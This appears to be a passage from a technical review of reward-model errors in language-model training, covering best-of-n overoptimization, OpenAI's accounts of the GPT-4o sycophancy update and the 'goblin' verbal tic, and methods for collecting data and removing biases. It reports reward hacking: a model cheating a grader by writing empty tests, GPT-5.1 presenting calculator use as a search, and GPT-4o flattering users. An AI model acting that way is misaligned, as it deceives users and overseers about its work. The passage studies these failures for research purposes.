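and in each of those cases the search returns it.

The calculation for training assumes that the overrated responses have gradients of ordinary size. An extreme score would violate that assumption if the advantage grew with the score. Many training methods divide advantages by their standard deviation within the group, which caps the advantage of one outlier among 16 responses at about 3.9, however high its score. Best-of-n needs no cap because it uses only the order of the scores.

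Limiting how far the policy drifts does not prevent these errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a bound of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ on the KL divergence that best-of-n can produce, which holds however bad the chosen response is. For n = 1,000, the bound is 5.9.

A low average error does not protect against this either. If the overrated responses are wrong by one unit and all others are scored perfectly, the mean squared error is 0.001, which a developer would probably call excellent. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can degrade once n passes a critical size, even when the mean squared error is small. Their alternative, which uses a penalty related to the Rényi divergence above, does not degrade as n grows.

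The same thing can happen without any distinct group of bad responses. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest score among correct responses and the highest among wrong ones. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$, the means matter most when n is small and the spreads matter most when n is large. When correct responses have the higher mean but wrong ones the wider spread, the wrong ones catch up at roughly

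$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

Suppose correct responses score one point higher than wrong ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong responses have the same standard deviation, the reward model orders 76% of pairs correctly and more sampling keeps helping. If theirs is 1.3, the model orders 73% correctly, but the highest-scoring wrong response matches the highest-scoring correct one at around 260 samples. At 1.5, accuracy is 71% and this happens at about seven samples. These sample counts are rough approximations, especially when the number is small, but they show that accuracy on pairs may be a poor guide to how the reward model performs when many responses are sampled.

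Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, observed this rise and fall in practice. They drew up to 1,024 responses per prompt from three language models and chose among them with four reward models. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, accuracy typically rose and then fell as the number of responses grew, while the reward model's score kept climbing. The upper end of the score distribution also varied widely in shape between prompts, so a number of responses that is safe for one prompt may be too large for another.

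Reinforcement learning can come to resemble best-of-n if it continues long enough on the same prompts. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\lambda)$ separately for each prompt, so at the optimum a scattered error distorts its own prompt as much as a shared one would. Short runs on fresh prompts stop far from the optimum. Wilson and colleagues expect scattered errors to become more harmful when training repeats the same prompts, because each prompt's errors can then accumulate, but they did not test this.

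## Reward errors found in deployed ChatGPT models

Training a commercial chatbot is more complicated than any of these experiments, because it combines many rewards and can reuse one model's outputs to train the next. OpenAI has published accounts of two reward errors that reached ChatGPT's users, one that contributed to frequent mentions of goblins and one that contributed to flattery of users. OpenAI calls its sources of reward "signals" and doesn't say which of them are trained reward models, so both cases are evidence about reward errors broadly, not necessarily about reward model errors.

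### Goblins and the Nerdy personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

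Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose among personalities, each defined by a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the conversation). The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality contained instructions to be a playful mentor and undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere.

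OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

The outputs in this comparison were not counterfactual pairs, though. An output that mentioned a goblin was probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. We therefore can't tell from the audit whether the reward favoured the words themselves or the style they tend to appear in. OpenAI also doesn't say how large the preference was, but even a small one could matter if it was in the same direction on most prompts.

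In the terms used for open reward models, this is a feature bias that applied only under one system prompt. Sorting ChatGPT's responses by personality made the bias obvious, but sorting them by subject might well not have revealed it.

### From one personality to the whole model

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of goblin mentions appeared without it. To find out why, OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt.

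This result also changes how to interpret the 66.7%. If mentions double both with and without the prompt, Nerdy's share of the total stays the same, so a habit can look confined to one personality for months while it grows everywhere.

According to OpenAI, a behaviour that reinforcement learning rewards under one condition can appear under others, and later training can then spread it further. Some of the rewarded outputs contained the tic, and developers use such outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Correcting the reward doesn't remove the habit once it is in the fine-tuning data.

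OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. It does not report retraining the same model without that reward, which would test this directly.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied the same question in the laboratory. They fine-tuned two small open models to use the word "Goblin" under a fixed system prompt, then measured how often the word appeared under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of responses under that prompt and 50.5% under the others, so the habit spread almost completely. When the training prompt was one called "Playful Mentor", the gap between the two rates was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit was largely limited to that prompt.

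A playful mentor is close to OpenAI's description of Nerdy, so this result seems to conflict with OpenAI's account. Training history may explain this. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt, then trained it again under one of three other prompts. The average gap was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the first round. Some of that drop is automatic, because the model was already mentioning goblins everywhere, but the second round also raised mentions about equally under all the prompts. ChatGPT's models go through many rounds of training, and recycled outputs could have had the same effect as the first round in this experiment.

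These models learned by imitation, not from a reward. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on programming problems with a grader that the model could fool by writing its own empty test. They trained the model under one system prompt. Afterwards it cheated in 49.8% of its responses under that prompt and in 41.8% to 54.7% under three others, one of which explicitly forbade cheating. So a reward error present under only one prompt can lead to about as much cheating under other prompts, at least in a small model.

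### What the repairs reached

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If former Nerdy users then saw goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else, mentions should have fallen by about two thirds. The remaining third came from the model's ordinary behaviour, which retiring the personality could not affect.

OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. Mentions of creatures rose again from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction hides the habit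 without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users switch the instruction off.

The GPT-5.5 result is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the personality prompt. It does not test whether removing the reward works, because GPT-5.5 was not trained entirely after the changes, and OpenAI's account includes no figures for a model that was.

People outside OpenAI had trouble finding the fault even when they knew what to look for. LMArena confirmed from its own traffic that successive GPT models used words like "goblin" more and more. But the blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes an attempt to reproduce this with short questions, such as a request for a creature that starts with G. GPT-5.5 didn't mention a goblin in any of 60 responses to three such questions, while the older GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" in 8 of 10 responses to one of them.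 The post cites this as evidence that training on human feedback wasn't the cause, but shortly afterward OpenAI traced the habit to a reward.

The questions tested whether the model would pick the word when asked for one, but the model's habit was to use it as a metaphor while discussing something else. One person who replied to the post had asked ChatGPT for wry humour, praised a goblin it mentioned, and then got more goblins every other turn. A test for bias toward a feature, even a single word, has to elicit the kind of response in which that feature occurs.

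### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The flattery case began a year earlier, with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

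OpenAI explained the error twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames too much focus on short-term feedback. The later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the error to several changes combined in the update, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

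An invented example shows how this can happen without any single reward getting worse. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering response 1 point below a candid one, while the thumbs reward scores it 1.5 points above. If the thumbs reward has weight $w$ and the primary reward has weight $1-w$, the flattering response's total advantage is

$$-(1-w) + 1.5w = 2.5w - 1.$$

Training discourages flattery at a weight of 0.3 and encourages it at 0.5, with the switch at 0.4. Testing each reward separately would reveal the same biases at both weights, because the error that matters lies in how the rewards combine. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

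The thumbs reward also mixed useful information with errors. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so discarding the signal would lose useful information. Controlled tests of open reward models found that justified and unjustified agreement were similarly entangled.

OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly gave good results. Offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality looked fine. In A/B tests, which compare results between a small share of users given the new model and those still using the old one, people seemed to like the new model. But A/B tests rely partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. A bias in how people rate responses would raise both the reward and the test result, so the test was not an independent check.

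None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was already researching related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because its metrics were good. OpenAI says these testers were concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports however that the team responsible for the model's tone called the update too sycophantic and was overruled by management. In both accounts, people noticed something that the metrics missed.

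Sycophancy is easy to describe and appears across subjects, so it looks like a feature bias. Its cause is much less certain than that of the goblins. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment", and restoring the old model reversed every change at once, so the success of that repair doesn't show how much the thumbs reward contributed.

### Which faults become public

Cases like these provide evidence that laboratory studies can't, because they involve real users, large models and many rewards at once, and the goblin case runs across several generations of models. They show that a bias simple enough to state in a sentence can survive a major developer's checks and change a product that hundreds of millions of people use. But we can't use them to estimate what share of all reward errors are like this, because a company is much more likely to publish an error that people have noticed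 and that its staff can trace.

OpenAI published both explanations after the problems had drawn public attention. It explained the sycophancy after users had complained and it had withdrawn the update. The goblin explanation appeared days after people found the odd instruction in Codex's public files, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. The goblin problem was also unusually easy to investigate because a search for one word finds nearly every case, while no such search would find the effects of a reward that slightly favoured weak arguments.

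Reports from users have a similar bias. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed research and public discussion of chatbots from eight developers. They collected 28 discussions and reviews but declined to estimate how common any verbal habit is, because nobody knows how many unremarkable responses users saw for each complaint. Developers can also change a model without renaming it. In September 2026, Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro three days after release with a version that repeats itself less, so complaints about that model may concern either version.

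A company's own audits avoid some of these problems, but they mainly find the kinds of behaviour they are designed to look for. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, when the models' mentions of goblins were increasing. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tools or producing forbidden content, and also searched for new kinds of misalignment. The only new kind they identified was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Frequent mentions of goblins were outside the audit's scope because they are neither forbidden content nor misalignment.

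Calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking, also has a short description. The audit would have had difficulty finding errors without one, because it looks for kinds of misbehaviour, and an error has to recur in a recognizable form to count as a kind. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A scattered reward error might make one answer about tax law slightly worse and another about poetry slightly too long, and each would look like an ordinary mistake.

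The effect on the public record could be large. Suppose a company's rewards have 20 faults that someone can describe in a sentence and 80 that nobody can describe. If the company traces and publishes one in ten of the describable faults and one in a thousand of the others, about 96% of the faults it publishes will be describable, although only a fifth of all its faults are. Published cases would then look much the same whether most reward errors were localized or diffuse.

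## Collecting new preference data where the model fails

When a developer can afford more labels, the best pairs to send to annotators depend on how the reward model's errors are distributed. If the errors are concentrated in one topic, as in case A of the invented example, labels on that topic are more useful than labels elsewhere.

In case C, where the model always prefers the longer response, more ordinary data would help little. Suppose the training set resembles the test set, so that the longer response is better in 7,500 of 10,000 pairs. Doubling the dataset with similar pairs would leave that share at 75%, and length would predict the label as well as before. To stop length from predicting the label, the developer would have to add 5,000 pairs to the original set in which the shorter response is better. Counterfactual pairs would work for this, but they should cover many topics, or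 the model may learn the correction for only one topic.

In case B no group of pairs deserves priority, so the remaining options are broader coverage, a better base model or cleaner labels. If each annotator is wrong on 20% of pairs, independently of the others, a majority vote of three is wrong on 10.4%. Collecting three labels per pair therefore nearly halves the label noise, but the same budget then covers only a third as many pairs.

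The results of targeted data collection are also evidence about whether errors are localized. If a few targeted pairs fix many errors, those errors probably had something in common. If targeted pairs do no better than random ones, the errors may be diffuse, or the developer may have chosen the wrong target.

### Using a reward model to find its own mistakes

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that looks for good responses the reward model scores too low and bad responses it scores too high. It doesn't need a list of suspected biases.

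To find the first kind, a policy trained on the preference data writes a response one token at a time. At each step it proposes its five most likely next tokens, and the reward model scores the unfinished response with each of them added. The method picks the token $t$ that minimizes

$$r(x, [y_{<i}, t]) - \alpha \log \pi(t \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far. The first term steers towards low scores and the second keeps the text fluent. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\alpha$, which for a positive $\alpha$ would favour the less likely tokens.) Scores for unfinished responses are only a rough guide, because the reward model learned from complete ones. For bad responses with high scores, the method uses a second policy, trained on the same data with the labels reversed, and steers towards high scores instead.

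REFORM keeps a new response only if the reward model misranks it against a response from the original pair. Let $y_+$ and $y_-$ be the preferred and rejected responses in that pair. A new good response that scores below $y_-$ becomes the preferred response in a new pair with $y_-$. A new bad response that scores above $y_+$ becomes the rejected response in a new pair with $y_+$. The researchers then train a new reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs. No person labels the new pairs, so the labels rest on the assumption that each policy generates the kind of response it was trained to generate.

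In one published example, a user asks how to attack a bank's computers. Both original responses explain how, while REFORM produced a refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals. The reward model scored the refusal −1.2 and the original rejected response 2.1. The garbled text or the refusal itself may have caused the low score. The researchers acknowledge that REFORM finds failures but doesn't explain them.

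The researchers describe the extra data as 5% of the training set, but their table shows a 10% increase. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset grows from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, and PKU BeaverTails, a safety dataset, from 73,907 to 81,297. They probably selected 5% of the original pairs and made two new pairs from each, one of each kind. But an increase of exactly 10% would mean that the reward model scored every new response wrongly, and they say the search for bad responses with high scores often failed. The table may therefore count pairs before filtering.

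REFORM adds few pairs in either case. RRM, an earlier method that builds extra pairs from responses already in the dataset, expands HH-RLHF to 340,296 pairs, eight times its original size. RRM adds 70 times as many pairs as the table lists for REFORM.

### More robust, but no more accurate

Pathmanathan and Huang tested robustness by altering preferred responses, either padding them, capitalizing harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words. They measured how much each change reduced the share of pairs that the reward model ordered correctly. On average, REFORM's reward models lost less accuracy than ordinary ones and those trained with RRM, though they did slightly worse on capitalization. In the conference version, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report an average improvement of 35% to 45%.

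On unaltered test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. Each test had 512 pairs, so the new reward models misordered 3 more pairs on HH-RLHF and 9 more on BeaverTails, which could be due to chance. Policies trained or selected with them did about as well as before, or slightly better.

So a small amount of data made the reward model much less sensitive to certain surface changes, which suggests that those failures share a cause. Ordinary errors did not decrease at all, perhaps because REFORM looks for failures near the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss. These are the easy pairs that the model already orders most confidently, and that reward models also tend to memorize. The pairs that the model misorders in ordinary use may lie elsewhere.

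The experiments also lack a control with an equal number of randomly altered responses. That control matters because ordinary pairs alone produced most of the gain on one test of RewardExplainer's repairs.

Targeted data can also harm the model when used alone. Fine-tuning the finished BeaverTails reward model on only the new pairs cut its ordinary accuracy to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty on changes to its internal representation raised this only to 52.3%. Pairs chosen for one weakness can evidently change scores on inputs far removed from it, so a developer needs to include ordinary data in the training as well.

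### Deciding during training which pairs to trust

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, collect no new labels. Before training, simple rules rewrite the preferred response in each pair to neutralize formatting, wordiness, tone and stock phrases. During training, the method checks how much the current reward model depends on those properties. Let $m_i$ be the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and $m_{i,k}$ the gap after rewrite $k$. The pair's sensitivity and its weight in the loss are

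$$s_i = \operatorname{mean}_k |m_i - m_{i,k}| + \mu f_i, \qquad w_i = \max(0.1,\ 1 - s_i),$$

where $f_i$ is the share of rewrites that reverse the model's preference and $\mu$ sets the penalty for a reversal. If rewriting changes the gap by 0.3 without reversing the preference, the pair keeps 70% of its weight. Training thus pays less attention to pairs that the model currently judges by their surface.

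The rules fix the list of possible shortcuts in advance, but the pairs to discount are chosen again as the model changes, and this timing matters. The table shows RM-Bench accuracy for a reward model built on Qwen3-4B. In the benchmark's Hard portion, the worse response has the more impressive style.

| When the method computes the weights | Hard (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 41.3 | 69.0 |
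| Once, before training | 38.5 | 66.4 |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 40.2 | 67.7 |
| Throughout training | 50.0 | 73.1 |

When the weights were computed only once, the model performed worse than one trained the ordinary way. A pair that teaches a shortcut at one stage of training may be harmless at another, so a fixed list of suspect pairs goes out of date.

Ordinary training left the model below 50% on Hard, as expected if it often favored style over substance. DynaCF raised it to about 50%. Accuracy on safety rose by 8.2 points, but mathematics gained only 1.9 and code 0.8, so these rewrites probably don't address the causes of most errors in those two subjects. The gains were also smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model, whose overall score on RewardBench 2 rose only from 67.9 to 68.0.

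Much larger and cleaner training data helped more than DynaCF. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models built on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B score 67.9% and 70.1% on Hard, against 50.0% and 54.4% with DynaCF. Broad data collection can therefore also reduce a bias that can be described, so its success doesn't prove that the errors were diffuse.

### Labels near known mistakes, and better labels

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the reward model's errors to guide data collection. Each of eight rounds begins by testing the current model on pairs that people have labelled carefully. For each pair the model misorders, they retrieve up to eight similar pairs from a large unlabelled pool. For each pair it orders correctly, they retrieve $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct order. A probability of 0.9 therefore brings in one new pair, and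 0.6 brings in four. Language models then label the new pairs, guided by similar examples that people have labelled.

This procedure relies on errors clustering by topic. It measures similarity using the prompt and a description of the task, so retrieval helps most if a mistake on one pair predicts mistakes on pairs with similar prompts and tasks. The paper's main experiments don't test this assumption separately, because they compare ways of labelling a random sample from the pool.

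Those comparisons do show the value of careful labels. The starting reward model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score to 71.4. When the same annotators also had guidelines for each pair, a search engine and other tools, the score reached 74.2. Adding 12 million pairs with their original labels did not improve the starting model. The developers also gained accuracy by reversing the labels on pairs they had discarded, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong.

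Accuracy also depends on the base model. On Precise Instruction Following, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen scored 17 points below the one built on Llama, although both were trained on the same 26 million pairs. More labels on that task might not close the gap. *RewardUQ* (2026) similarly concludes that most earlier work on reward models with uncertainty estimates would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned for reward modelling.

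### Asking about uncertain pairs

Active learning, in which the model's own uncertainty determines what annotators label next, needs no known mistakes. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for labelling pairs whose order is still in doubt. Their simpler algorithm estimates the score gap for every pair with a margin of error, then selects the pair with the largest value of

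$$\text{margin of error} - |\text{estimated gap}|.$$

A gap of 2 ± 1.5 scores −0.5 because its sign is already clear. A gap of 0.2 ± 0.6 scores 0.4 and takes priority, even though its estimate is more precise.

In their analysis, targeting helps more when difficulty is concentrated. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated kinds of comparison, all easy except one whose true gap is a small number $\epsilon$. A method that only reduces uncertainty evenly needs about $d/\epsilon^2$ labels to get the sign of every gap right, while theirs needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. If all 100 kinds were equally hard, each kind would need about 100 labels and targeting would have no advantage. However, the theory assumes that a fixed set of features can express the true preferences exactly.

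Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared selection rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Thirty language models answered about 60,000 prompts, and for each prompt, each rule chose two answers for a language-model judge to compare. The researchers trained a reward model and, separately, a policy on the resulting pairs. The table gives the reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 and the policy's average gain over four other tests, both in percentage points.

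| Which two answers | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Two that are probably among the best | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| Probable best and its closest rival | 23.0 | 1.6 |
| Probable best and probable worst | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 33.9 | 12.0 |

Choosing uncertain pairs did not clearly beat choosing at random, because the researchers treat differences of less than 2 points on RewardBench 2 as noise. Two rules that compare strong answers did worse than random choice. The best rule for reward models beat random choice by 6.1 points, but it selects pairs that probably differ greatly in quality, the opposite of Zhao and Jun's advice. Such pairs may help because the judge labels them more reliably. If so, the gain is evidence about label noise and only weak evidence about where the reward model fails.

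These systems usually measure uncertainty by disagreement among several scoring networks, so they will rarely select pairs that expose a bias all the networks share.

### Labelling the policy's latest responses

A fixed set of responses also becomes less relevant as the policy changes. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) compares four ways of collecting labels for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The offline method labels only the starting policy's responses. The periodic method collects fresh responses every 25,600 labels and retrains from scratch, while the online method updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. The fourth method is also online, but it samples 16 responses per prompt and requests a preference label for the two whose order is most uncertain, whereas the plain online method picks two at random.

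The fourth method matched the offline method using fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000. It also did better than the plain online method, so choosing by uncertainty helped here. The figure of a 1,000-fold reduction in labels is an extrapolation to a million labels.

Some of the benefit may come from avoiding comparisons between near-identical responses. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative pair gave different answers. Skipping near-identical pairs saves labels even if the reward model's errors are completely scattered. The labels came from a larger reward model that simulated human choices and also judged the final policies, so a bias in that model would count as a preference to learn.

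*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no such gain with direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The paper's selection rule chose the prompts with the least predictable responses, then the pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by the policy. The rule's win rate was not consistently higher than that of random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long. The experiments covered one rule and models of up to 7 billion parameters. DeepMind's researchers had also found that methods without a reward model were not competitive, which may explain part of the difference in results.

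Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When it trained on random pairs about harmlessness, its accuracy on general tests fell by an average of 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the average changed by less than half a point. Active selection made training steadier, which it could do whether or not the errors were concentrated.

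## Removing a known bias from a trained reward model

Collecting new preference data usually means retraining the reward model. A developer who knows of a bias can instead correct the trained model, as Fein and colleagues did when they projected out the directions for length and hedging. If each bias affected the policy separately, removing one would leave the others unchanged.

### Fixing the neurons that track style

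In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used a method called CIRM to correct for five style features at once: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and overlap (the share of a response's words that also appear in the prompt). They ran the reward model on 500 benchmark examples and correlated each neuron's activation at the end of the response with each feature. They treated the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations with a feature as specific to that bias.

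When the reward model scores a new response, CIRM replaces the activations of those neurons with their median values over the 500 examples. A comparison between two responses then becomes

$$r(x,y_1;\,m^*) - r(x,y_2;\,m^*),$$

where $m^*$ stands for the fixed medians. Any effect of style that reaches the score only through those neurons cancels. In two reward models, GRM (2 billion parameters) and FsfairX (7 billion), the method fixed fewer than 2% of the neurons, and most of them were in the early layers.

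The effect on RewardBench was tiny. On pairs where the better response was the shorter one, accuracy rose from 89.34% to 89.42% for GRM and from 77.93% to 78.02% for FsfairX, or about one more correct pair in 1,200 for each model. On pairs where the better response had fewer paragraphs, both models got slightly worse, although the method was meant to improve their accuracy there. The researchers suggest that the corrections for different features may interfere with one another.

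RM-Bench is more informative because it separates pairs by style. The better response has the more impressive style in Easy pairs, the same style as the worse response in Normal pairs, and the plainer style in Hard pairs. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on Easy and Hard pairs. The table compares CIRM with two methods that correct only for length. One subtracts a fixed penalty per character, and the other estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts that estimate.

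| Reward model | Correction | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | none | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 41.0 |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 38.6 |
| GRM | length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 32.8 |
| GRM | length regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 2.6 |
| FsfairX | none | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 38.6 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 39.9 |
| FsfairX | length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 22.8 |
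| FsfairX | length regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | −20.4 |

CIRM left most of the style bias in place. Shinoda and colleagues count it as an advantage that the method doesn't reduce accuracy on Easy pairs, but this is largely because it changes little. The length regression nearly closed the gap for GRM and, with the same settings, reversed it for FsfairX.

No correction changed a model's overall accuracy by as much as 2 points. The corrections mostly fixed errors on pairs where style had misled the model and introduced errors on pairs where style had helped it. On Normal pairs, where the styles match, GRM misordered 28.5% and FsfairX 24.3%, and no correction changed either figure by more than 1.6 points. Most of those errors must therefore have causes other than style.

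The researchers also had each reward model pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained policies on the resulting pairs. CIRM helped more in this test. Applying it to GRM raised a Llama policy's length-adjusted win rate from 37.5% to 41.9% and its unadjusted win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%, both slightly above the results with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For a Gemma policy, the same change added only 0.4 points to the adjusted win rate and lowered the unadjusted one by 0.6. The policies' answers stayed about as long as before, so shorter answers don't explain the improvement.

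### Removing one feature from the score

*Reward Bias Substitution* gives a mathematical account of how repairing one bias can strengthen another. It starts with a list of measurable features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as length, stated confidence and flattery. A linear regression of the reward on these features, over the audit distribution, gives each feature a weight:

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r],$$

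where $\Phi$ is the list written as a column. To remove feature $i$, one subtracts its estimated contribution from every score:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

If we repeat the regression on the same data, feature $i$ now has a weight of exactly zero and every other weight is unchanged, so by this measure the repair affects only that bias. This result follows from the algebra and would hold even if the repair made the policy worse.

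A policy trained on the repaired reward can change in other ways because the features of its responses are correlated. Take an invented case with two features, length and stated confidence, both measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. Suppose they are normally distributed with correlation matrix $\Sigma$, and the reward is $g_1 \times \text{length} + g_2 \times \text{confidence}$. Optimizing this reward with a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ then leaves the spread and the correlation of the features as they were and shifts their averages by

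$$\frac{\Sigma g}{\lambda}.$$

Hedging adds words, so let the correlation between length and confidence be −0.5. With $g = (1, 0.6)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the shifts are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With the length bias in place, the policy becomes much wordier and barely more confident. Removing the bias changes the weights to $(0, 0.6)$ and the shifts to $(-0.3, 0.6)$, so confidence rises six times as much. The weight on confidence was already 0.6, but the reward for length had limited the rise in confidence because long answers tend to hedge. The answers also end up shorter than the starting policy's, although the repaired reward gives length no weight.

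| Correlation | Length shift, original reward | Length shift, repaired | Confidence shift, original reward | Confidence shift, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| +0.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

If the correlation is positive, the same repair reduces both biases, because the reward for length had also been raising confidence. In general, removing the first weight changes the second average by $-\rho g_1/\lambda$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. A partial repair doesn't avoid the problem in the negative case, since leaving a length weight of 0.3 would keep length at its starting level but confidence would still rise by 0.45.

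Biases that can be described separately therefore can't always be removed separately. Each bias in this example has a one-line description and its own weight, which the regression recovers exactly. But unless the correlation is zero, any change to the length weight also changes the policy's confidence. If a policy doesn't improve after a repair, that isn't good evidence that the reward model's errors were diffuse, because the errors may follow two simple rules and the developer may have corrected only one.

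The correlation is a property of the policy's responses, not of the reward model, and its sign is often uncertain. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyses 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict in which other Reddit users judged them to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't, so a penalty on length might encourage flattery on these prompts. The paper also cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues that points the other way, in which a policy trained to exploit only verbosity or only sycophancy increased both.

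### Six outcomes of a repair

The paper classifies repairs by comparing the policies that the original and repaired rewards produce. The classification depends on whether true quality rose or fell and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if it gives no further information about quality once the prompt and the other features are known.

| True quality | No other spurious feature shifts | Another spurious feature shifts |
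|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
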